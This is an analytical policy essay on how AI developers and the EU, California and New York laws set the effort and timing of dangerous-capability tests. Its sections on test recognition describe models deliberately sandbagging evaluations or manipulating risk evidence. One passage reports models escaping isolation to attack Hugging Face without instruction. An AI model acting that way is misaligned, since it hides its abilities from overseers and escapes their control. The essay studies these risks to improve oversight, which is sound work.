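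Anthropic took several precautions against this. Testers were to train the model in general computer use, including practice on tasks similar to the real ones, and to make it as willing to help as possible. They could spend roughly $1,000 on each attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Someone then had to read the records to work out why the model had failed, in case it had got stuck in a loop that better software would have prevented.

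Fifty attempts at $1,000 each cost $50,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The expense of running the model was therefore hardly a reason to try less, though skilled staff time is much scarcer than money.

### From the 1% rule to "significant effort"

The 2023 policy also counted a model as having reached the next safety level if it could do one of the listed dangerous things immediately, or after post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Strictly, the 1% defined which abilities counted, not how much testers had to spend, although Anthropic later described the rule as using 1% of compute for elicitation. A separate clause required testers to make an effort and called for techniques "close to our best".

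The 1% figure had a sound basis, since most fine-tuning in the survey by Davidson and colleagues cost less than 1% of the original training, so the rule covered much of what an attacker might try. But an attacker's budget doesn't depend on what the developer spent. The rule covers $50,000 of extra work on a model that cost $5 million to train, and many criminal groups could spend more than that. On a $2 billion model it covers $20 million, which very few could afford.

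In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the number with a standard based on realistic attackers. Under the version of its policy in force in 2025, Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model, even with enough resources for their results to indicate what such attackers could do. The researchers had to assume that somebody might steal the weights or trick the model into answering, and so test it without its safety training. At a minimum, they would fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

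This standard is better in principle because it starts from who might misuse the model, but it is harder to check. Anthropic didn't specify the attackers' budget, and it only promised to "consider" the gains from expert prompting, agent software and further fine-tuning, which it could do by estimating them instead of running experiments. The minimum also no longer included practice on similar tasks, which was probably the most useful part of the 2023 instructions for a model that has broad knowledge but does a particular kind of work poorly.

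By July 2026, Anthropic had changed the standard to a promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. Capability tests are one way it might do this. The main text of the policy sets no minimum for fine-tuning, handling refusals or the number of attempts.

| Promise | Effort | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Techniques close to its best, with post-training worth under 1% of training cost counted | For autonomy tests, up to ten tries and practice on similar tasks |
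| Anthropic, 2024–26 | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers | Basic fine-tuning and few refusals |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The high end of what attackers would manage, with the best agent software available | A negligible rate of refusals |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Significant effort" | None |

An employee in 2023 could have counted the tries and reported that there were only three. Nobody can check "significant effort" this way, because a busy week and a six-month project might both qualify. Anthropic now requires its external reviewers to know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and asks them to judge the rigour of its analysis. A good reviewer would probably notice weak elicitation, and could object to it even if the testers had met a fixed minimum. But most of Anthropic's reports don't require this review.

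### Which attacker the testers imitate

OpenAI's tests, too, should approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model with the access the company expects people to have. This is why its example of when to fine-tune is a model whose weights will be public.

Anthropic was more cautious in its 2024 rule because it assumed that a model could be stolen. Under OpenAI's approach, a model that will stay on the company's own servers may never need fine-tuning for the tests, which saves a lot of work and is reasonable if the weights are secure. However, OpenAI uses the same tests to decide which models need its High standard of security. If a model falls just short of High but would reach it after fine-tuning on biology, OpenAI could store it under weaker security, even though a thief could do that fine-tuning.

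Google DeepMind promises only to try to allow for appropriate computation and likely agent software. Microsoft made a stronger promise in its first framework, in February 2025. That promise included fine-tuning a model to improve the capability being tested and matching the effort to the resources of the actors in each threat model.

These promises are hard to compare because the companies mostly leave the details out. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests. Two companies could each test the same model with the "best" agent software they had, and one could still get twice the other's score.

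### How far scores have moved

Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much a modest effort can improve a hacking agent. They used no outside help and no more than eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. The agent's score on a public set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score, which would take an agent from 50% to above 70%.

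Eight chip-hours cost perhaps a few tens of dollars, which is far below 1% of the training cost of any frontier model and affordable for almost any attacker. But the exercises were fairly easy, and an agent that gets better at them may not improve as much at attacking a well-defended company. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a low score can be misleading than that a particular model is dangerous.

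OpenAI found a limit to such gains in August 2025, when it was preparing to release the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model. Anyone would be able to fine-tune the model, so OpenAI first fine-tuned versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Even these versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in both fields.

A developer can't safely apply a standard correction, such as adding 40% to every score, because the gain depends on the model, the task and how well the testers had done before. The gpt-oss experiment is the more useful kind of evidence for a release decision because OpenAI tested the worst case on the model it was deciding whether to release. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to do so, since it could never take the weights back once it had released them.

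### Anthropic's 2024 testing round

In October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that some tests in its latest round had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. In best-of-N, the model produces several answers and the testers keep the best. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Neither technique was new or expensive, and an attacker would very likely have used both.

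Anthropic said that its internal report had disclosed the gaps, that it believed the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low, and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically. Stein-Perlman did not believe the claim about low risk, which seemed to him to conflict with the admission, but he accepted that better elicitation would probably not have taken the models over a threshold.

A member of Anthropic's stress-testing team then gave a more precise account. The employee wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that they were unlikely to have crossed them even with better testing. Unlike Anthropic's statement, which was about how much ability the testers had missed, this account addressed whether the missed ability mattered.

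The employee's argument is good when a model scores far below the alarm threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% of the tasks, and a model passes 10% in a badly run test. Better elicitation would have to multiply that score by five to change the conclusion. If the next model passes 30% in an equally bad test, multiplying the score by 1.7 is enough. A company can therefore rely on careless testing only while its models are weak, and it may not notice when they no longer are, because it uses the same careless test to measure how close they are to the threshold.

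In this case the distance was uncertain too. Anthropic admitted in the same review that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer its policy called for, and that it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. That was probably right, and no later evidence suggests that those models were dangerous. But the buffer was supposed to absorb errors in elicitation, and here the buffer and the elicitation were both in doubt.

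The 2023 policy said that if a deployed model turned out to be able to pass the tests after all, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses amounted to an emergency. The admission in 2024 didn't trigger this procedure, because nobody had shown that a model could pass with better elicitation, and showing that would have required running better tests.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them. There is good evidence for the need for better tracking, but less for the need for flexibility. Anthropic says it used the three days past its deadline to improve elicitation, but more flexible rules would not have made anyone add chain-of-thought prompting.

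### The dispute over fine-tuned models at OpenAI

The April 2025 Financial Times report on shorter testing at OpenAI also included a complaint about fine-tuning. OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to see how far somebody could misuse them, for instance by training them on specialist material about viruses. According to the newspaper, the company had done this only in a limited way, with an older, less capable model, and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after the same training.

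Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the original commitment but said the public deserved to know if OpenAI wasn't following through on it. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to do this kind of fine-tuning, that it was confident its methods were the best it could manage, and that its reports described them openly.

The reply has some merit. A test team has to choose the training material, the amount of training and when to stop, and two competent teams would choose differently. But the lack of a standard recipe is a reason to publish the one used. It doesn't explain why the company would fine-tune an old model rather than a new one, whose dangers are unknown.

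OpenAI's rewritten framework, published a few days later, made the dispute less likely to recur. Fine-tuning is now an example of what testers might do if attackers would have the access needed to fine-tune the model. OpenAI can therefore skip it for a model on its own servers and still say it has followed the framework.

In practice OpenAI has since gone further in some cases, as it did with gpt-oss. By 2026 it was deliberately reducing models' safeguards to test for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models involved in the Hugging Face breach had fewer safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". They got around the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to.

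Good elicitation is risky as well as expensive. The version of a model that gives the most accurate result doesn't refuse harmful tasks, has good tools, and keeps trying after it fails. Testing that version requires much stronger containment than asking questions of a chatbot that refuses such tasks. Building the containment first is better than using the risk as an excuse to test less, because an attacker with a stolen or jailbroken model wouldn't hold back.

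### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far assumes that the model performs as well as it can during testing. In 2023, Anthropic expected that a misaligned model at a higher safety level might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some kinds of tests. In its current policy, Anthropic declines to make guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

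A model may detect signs that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes seemed to, and still perform as well as it can. Recognising a test mainly casts doubt on tests of behaviour, since a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being observed. The concern for tests of ability is that a model may deliberately underperform.

Suppose the hypothetical model with a 10% success rate deliberately fails half of the attempts it would otherwise have passed. Its measured rate falls to 5%, and its chance of setting off Anthropic's 2023 alarm falls from 77% to 32%, just as it did with clumsy prompts. If the model instead fails every task of a certain kind, the failures are no longer independent, and testers will learn no more from a thousand attempts at those tasks than from one.

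This weakens any promise about effort. The testers can spend the full budget, use the best tools and make every attempt, and the company will have kept its promise even if it learns almost nothing about the model. A promise about results is stronger. Anthropic's 2024 policy came closer to one because it required the company to explain why the tests turned out as they did and to check that the results reflected the model's abilities rather than a fault in the test.

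OpenAI lists sandbagging among the problems it is still researching, and suggests either finding a form of elicitation that overcomes it or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. Both are sensible, but OpenAI first has to notice that the model is holding back. The upper bound is also hard to set. If a model scores 5% on a biology test, OpenAI would have to decide whether it could have scored 10% or 60%, and couldn't tell which from the test result.

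Fine-tuning seems to be the most promising way to overcome sandbagging. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide certain skills, so that they knew what each model could do, and then compared ways of recovering those skills. Good prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered what the most resistant model was hiding. These models were trained to hide their skills, and a capable model with its own reasons to hide might resist fine-tuning too. Still, the result counts against leaving fine-tuning out of the minimum, as Anthropic has done since February 2026, or reserving it mainly for models whose weights will be public, as OpenAI's example suggests.

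Anthropic recommends a very high standard of evidence for any developer that reaches the company's threshold for automated research. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and developers should carefully consider whether the models have manipulated the key evidence. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

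A developer could make its effort much easier to judge by publishing a few facts with each result: how many attempts the model had, what they cost, how often the model refused, whether anyone fine-tuned it on similar tasks, and how often it appeared to recognise the test. None of this would help an attacker much. Outsiders could then at least distinguish a model that failed after a hundred serious attempts from one that failed after three.

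## What the law requires on timing and scope

For several years, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run risked little more than bad publicity. The European Union and California now have laws in force for the most advanced AI models, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. EU law requires companies to assess the dangers of their models, and a detailed code describes when and how to do it. California mainly requires each large developer to publish its own rules for assessment and follow them, so what a developer must do depends heavily on the rules it writes.

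### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. It puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

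A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do when training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate the total before it starts the main training run. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission.

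This trigger can apply months before there is a model to test, and it doesn't require anyone to predict whether the model will be dangerous. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. It can't avoid these duties by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also extend them to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

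Like any fixed compute threshold, this one misses more models as training methods improve, so the Commission can change it or add benchmarks. The Commission also expects companies below it to keep counting compute throughout a model's life, in case later training brings the total above the threshold.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But the Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main pretraining run, so for a model that the company later sells, the duties start during development. A model that the company never intends to sell, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, seems to fall outside the definition.

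### When the Code of Practice calls for a test

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets its duties, although following it isn't conclusive proof. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two levels of testing.

At the lower level, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points, but has to describe them in its safety framework and justify them. The Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools a model can use. The results may lead the company to look more closely or to run a full assessment.

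A full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this at least before putting the model on the market. After that, it must do another full assessment in two situations.

One trigger is a change that gives the developer reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more inference compute, new uses, a serious incident, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. This trigger is much broader than the companies' old compute measures.

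The other trigger is the passing of six months, if the model is among the company's most capable on the market. Anthropic dropped a similar rule from its own policy in February 2026, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework never had one, but a company that signs the Code still commits to a six-month interval. The Code makes exceptions when the model hasn't changed, when a more capable one will be on the market in less than a month, or when the model counts as "similarly safe" to an older one. The company can also reuse any part of its last assessment that is still appropriate, so the new assessment could involve fairly little new testing.

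The Code is strictest about deliberate changes. If a company makes a material change to a model, it has to finish the full assessment and update its report before it offers the changed version. For a problem it discovers later, it only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" of becoming aware of it. This time limit has the same weakness as Anthropic's 30-day limit for internal models, because both start when the company notices something.

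Before release, the company must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. This could be the most useful rule in the chapter. If the company writes that its case fails once the model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, it sets itself an exact trigger before it knows how the next version will score. But it could also write something as vague as "a major increase in cyber capability", and then it would have to decide what "major" means when it is ready to release the next version.

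All of this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its main justification straight away. The extension doesn't allow the company to run the assessment late.

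### Models that count as "similarly safe"

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an older one the company already understands, called a safe reference model. The new model must meet three conditions: the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm; it scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error"; and no other known difference would materially increase the risk.

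This is in effect a screening test. A model that passes doesn't need independent outside testing, and the company doesn't have to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it.

The Code doesn't define a "negligible" margin of error, and the definition can greatly affect whether a model passes. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, and the company compares them on 20 benchmarks with independent errors. If "negligible" means one standard error of the difference, the new model has only about a 3% chance of passing on all 20. If it means two standard errors, the chance is 63%. The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. But it requires them to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors, which should push doubtful cases towards more testing.

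Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 on several tests. To treat it as similarly safe, Anthropic would have had to argue in its report to the AI Office that these increases were minor, which is more than its own policy required.

The rules for reference models have a gap. A model normally has to go through a full assessment before it can serve as one, but any model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception mattered more in 2025 than it does now, because few of today's leading models would score as low as one from early 2025. It could still help a company that releases small, cheap models.

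The reference model can also change, because a new model can become the reference for the next one once it has completed the full process and the AI Office has its report. A company could therefore disregard a minor increase at each step while the total kept growing. The same problem arises when a company measures 4x from its previous release. A company may keep the original reference model instead, and it would be wise to do so.

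### How hard a signatory must test

The Code is more specific about elicitation than the companies' current frameworks. In a full assessment, signatories must use at least "state-of-the-art" techniques, which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. They must give the model tools like those it will have in real use, and match the skill of people who might realistically misuse it. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues list fine-tuning, better prompts, longer running time and better agent software as ways to do this.

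Testers must also have enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had less than one week in early 2025. Because the figure is not a fixed minimum, a company could argue that its automated tests need less time, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why its case was unusual.

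The Model Report must explain how the company elicited the model's abilities and how scores compare across versions, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office could use this information to check a claim that an early checkpoint was nearly identical to the final model, or to see that a model had failed a test because it kept misreading its instructions. The public would see much less, since companies publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

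Even so, the company still fills in many of the terms that decide when it tests and how it reads the results:

| Term in the Code | What the company decides | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate trigger points" | When to run lighter tests | It must justify them in its framework |
| "Materially undermined" | Whether a change calls for another full assessment | The Code's examples, and the conditions the company wrote down in advance |
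| "Reasonable amount of time" | How quickly to respond to a problem it discovers | A deliberate change has to wait for the assessment |
| Risk tiers | Which level of capability is too dangerous | They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level |
| Safety margin | How much room to leave for error | It must allow for weak elicitation and later improvements |

A company takes a greater risk when it interprets the Code in its own favor than when it does so with its own framework. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable *and necessary* for assessing or reducing the risk, and signatories accept that every measure should be read in light of that purpose. A company that ran lighter tests only after a hundredfold rise in training compute would have a trigger and a written justification, but it would struggle to show that this choice was suitable for catching dangers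 early.

### Updates by the developer and by others

The Commission avoids much of the argument about what counts as a new model by treating everything the original company does after the main pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. A point release is therefore not a new model, but it isn't exempt, because the duty to assess lasts as long as the model does. The company must consider whether the update undermines its existing case, whatever it calls the update.

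Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, says that this test applies only to such companies and that their duties are then limited to the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, Freshfields, another law firm, says it uses a third of 10^25 operations instead.

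A third is a very high threshold. If a developer releases the weights of a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, another company would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 operations to modify it before becoming responsible for the result. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computation as the original training. A company could therefore train the open model on virology, make it much more dangerous, and remain far below the threshold.

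The high threshold makes sense because thousands of businesses fine-tune models for harmless purposes and few could carry out a full assessment. But it leaves only the original developer with a duty to consider such changes, and the developer must do so before releasing the weights. The Code does require the developer to have safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how it plans to release the model.

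### Enforcement in the EU

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers. The office can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Some older models still benefit from a transitional period.

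The AI Office plans to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, rather than with fines. These dialogues could work well for questions of timing and scope, because an official can ask why a company treated an update as immaterial without first having to prove a violation. But they take place between the company and the AI Office, so outsiders might never learn about a dispute over a late or missing assessment.

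Staffing may limit the EU AI Office more than its legal powers do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Checking whether a safety margin is wide enough takes much the same expertise as setting one, and the companies are hiring from the same small pool of experts.

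The Commission also can't settle every disagreement about wording, because its guidelines aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it leaves out several stricter requirements from an earlier bill, including safety procedures before training and annual third-party audits.

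AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification. It therefore includes post-training compute, which Anthropic's effective compute measure left out, but it measures only raw operations, not how much they improve the model.

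Most assessment duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors but had only $100 million in revenue could train one of the world's largest models without having to publish a framework.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including setting and assessing capability thresholds, reviewing assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and managing the risks of internal use.

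The law also requires a transparency report on or before the day a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In the report, a large developer has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card is enough if it contains this information.

SB 53 would have changed the argument over whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model that needed a system card, because the answer would depend on how much compute OpenAI had used. The company would know that figure, and the state could ask about it in court. The 22-day wait for a Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would also be hard to defend now. Under the law, giving outsiders a model doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it, but few people would say that was the main purpose of a free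 release to anyone with an account.

The law sets no minimum test. A company has to summarise the assessments its framework required, so if the framework required none, the company has nothing to summarise.

SB 53 leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires a company's framework to describe how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could write that any update scoring ten points higher on a dangerous-capability test counts as a substantial modification. Another could write that an update counts only after a new pretraining run. Both would have described how they decide, but the second would almost never have to report on an update.

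A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. The company can choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, and doesn't need the office's agreement. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not learn which schedule a company chose or what it found.

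The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's 3% limit is €600 million, so even several violations in California would cost much less than the maximum EU fine.

### How a company's own trigger becomes law

The most important requirement in SB 53 may be that a large developer "comply with" its own framework. A developer that breaks a rule in its framework violates the law, even though the state did not choose that rule.

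Anthropic once promised to run a full assessment after a 4x increase in effective compute. If a company put that promise in its framework today and let a model reach 5x without an assessment, the Attorney General could sue. The same applies to deadlines. If the deadline that Anthropic missed by three days in 2024 had been in a framework under SB 53, the delay would have violated state law, though presumably in a minor way.

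Employees would also be in a stronger position, because a tester who saw a model pass the 4x threshold without an assessment could report a breach of a specific clause. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The law has much less effect on a vague promise. If the framework commits the company to testing "regularly" or "as appropriate", the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that a particular gap between tests was too long. For this reason, a company's lawyers might well advise it to write "a meaningful increase", which carries little legal risk, instead of a number such as "4x".

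A company can also change its trigger, but it has to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. On a literal reading, it could relax the trigger on 1 June, release a model on 5 June without the assessment that the old version required, and publish the change on 30 June. In the meantime, it couldn't claim to be following the old version, because the law prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance.

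The Code of Practice goes further on this point, requiring signatories to implement the processes in their framework and keep the framework at least "state of the art". They must also review their adherence to it at least once a year, including any instances where they didn't follow it. A signatory that replaced a numerical trigger with "regularly" would still have to explain why the new trigger was appropriate.

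### Two texts written to meet the laws

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to serve as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code.

A promise in OpenAI's governance framework clearly binds the company under California law, but one that appears only in its Preparedness Framework may not. The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts, because SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. That argument seems reasonable, but OpenAI could reasonably answer that it named the governance framework as its framework under the law.

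Some of the wording in the governance framework is firm. Models within its scope "undergo" automated tests before deployment, so a release without them would be a breach. But in several places OpenAI's version is looser than the Code:

| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests | Signatories "will" run them at appropriate trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
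| Six-month update | The company provides an updated report unless an exception applies | OpenAI decides every six months whether to update |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities have not changed | Capabilities have not *materially* changed |

The third difference is one word, but it could decide many cases. Almost every update changes a model's capabilities a little, so a company would rarely qualify for the Code's exception. Under OpenAI's wording, it could qualify whenever staff judged the change to be small. OpenAI's document is a public summary, and the full version it must give the AI Office may be stricter. As a signatory, OpenAI has accepted the Code's wording, so the summary doesn't reduce its obligations in Europe, but California has no equivalent safeguard.

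SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", but OpenAI's document never uses that phrase. The closest passages concern changes that could affect its EU reports and possible triggers for lighter tests. OpenAI could argue that these passages show its approach well enough. A regulator could fairly answer that readers can't tell from them which updates will get a transparency report in California.

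METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, with example wording that any company can copy and placeholders to fill in. It has separate sections for timing and for similarly safe models, whereas OpenAI puts its rules on both into a few lines about reporting. Separate sections make these subjects harder to leave out, but don't make the chosen trigger stricter. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the Code and isn't necessarily what METR considers a good framework.

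### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with a close copy of California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

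The copy includes the important gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, the same trigger for transparency reports and the same undefined "substantially modified". But a few changes give the state more control:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must do | Describe how the company "approaches" each subject | Describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject |
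| A different schedule for internal-use summaries | The company chooses it and notifies the state | The state office has to agree |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

The words "in detail" could matter for triggers. A company that told California it tests models "as appropriate" has arguably described its approach, but it would have more trouble convincing New York that the description was detailed.

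The bigger difference is that New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law. The office could perhaps explain what counts as a substantial modification. A New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require it to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Another Senate bill calls for reports on whether each developer has kept to its framework and where the text needs to be clearer. Minimum standards would address the main weakness of the California model, under which the state enforces developers' commitments but has no say in how strong they are.

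### One update under two laws

Suppose a developer has trained a model using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It carries out a full assessment and releases the model on 1 March. On 1 July it wants to release an update with more reinforcement learning and a new set of security tools. The update scores only slightly higher on general benchmarks, but its success rate on a hard hacking test has risen from 20% to 35%. The developer has signed the Code and is large enough for all of California's rules to apply.

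| | EU, under the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover the model? | Yes, it is over 10^25 | Yes, it is over 10^26 |
| What decides the outcome? | Whether the update materially undermines the March case for accepting the risks | Whether it is "substantially modified" by the company's own description |
| If yes | A full assessment and an updated report before 1 July | A public report by 1 July, summarising the assessments its framework required |
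| If no | An updated report by 1 September, unless an exception applies | No report on the update |

If the company wrote in March that its case would fail above 30% on the hacking test, then under the EU rules it clearly has to finish a full assessment before release. If that takes a month, testing has to start by the beginning of June. If the company wrote only that a "major" increase would undermine the case, it can argue that 15 points isn't major. That would be risky, because the Code lists both post-training and new tools as examples of material changes, and the AI Office will eventually see the scores. Even if the argument succeeds, the six-month rule should require a full assessment that covers the update by September, provided the model is still one of the company's most capable.

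In California, the same update could lead to a detailed public report or to nothing, depending on the company's rule. A company whose rule is based on a ten-point gain must publish a report on release day, while one whose rule is based on new pretraining runs doesn't have to, however good the model has become at hacking. Even the company with the stricter rule only has to summarise the tests its framework prescribes, which might be a few automated ones.

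California does better than Europe on public access. Any report it requires is public on the day the model is released, while the fuller European report goes to officials.

The outcome also depends on the size of the original model. If training had used 5 × 10^25 operations, the European duties would be the same and California's wouldn't apply. If it had used 9.5 × 10^25 and the update added another 10^25, the update would take the model over California's threshold. The updated version would then be the first to count as a frontier model, and the company would probably have to report on it as a "new" one, whatever its framework says about modifications.

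## How assessment can shrink without a breach, and whether flexibility is justified

California now holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a lot still depends on triggers that the developers wrote themselves. The main worry about those triggers fits into a short argument:

1. A developer owes an assessment only when a trigger applies.
2. The developer defines the trigger, or judges whether it applies.
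3. People outside the company can't see that an assessment never came due.

If the first two premises are true, a developer can test less and still comply with every sentence of its policy. If the third is also true, outsiders probably won't notice. The argument doesn't assume that anyone wants to test less, and it doesn't show that any company has done so.

### Whether a duty needs a trigger

The first premise is true of all the companies' texts, and even of the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories to the Code owe a full assessment only at certain points, such as before a model goes on the market, though they can't choose that point themselves.

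A defender of the companies could accept the premise but argue that it doesn't matter much, because assessments are useful mainly for leading to safeguards, and a company can add safeguards without waiting for a clear result. Anthropic did this in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the 2026 version of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI likewise promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

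Skipping one assessment matters less if a company already applies its best protections to everything it sells. But those protections cover only the dangers the company has already decided to guard against. A company can't tell from its strong filters on pathogen questions whether a model can break into hardened computer systems. OpenAI found out whether Astra could by testing it.

### How much the developer controls

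The second premise is too strong. A company cannot change when six months have passed since an assessment, and its staff can look up the number of operations used in training. The company has more control over effective compute, because it picks the tasks and fits the curve, and it has the most control over whether a model counts as "significantly more capable".

A better objection is that "the developer" is many people with different interests. A product manager may want a quick release, while the person responsible for the safety policy may want another month of tests. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Officer report to the board every quarter and note any deficiencies in carrying out the policy. Anthropic now lets staff report possible violations to at least one executive who doesn't answer to that officer, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. The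 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that the company must consult before changing the policy, can demand an external review of a Risk Report.

These checks should make deliberate evasion harder, since more people would have to go along with it. They help less with an honest but convenient judgement. An employee who thinks a new model is "significantly more capable" can say so, but the officer decides how to interpret the policy, and a colleague who disagrees hasn't broken any rule. The trust's power is also limited, because a review of a Risk Report starts from the models the company put in it.

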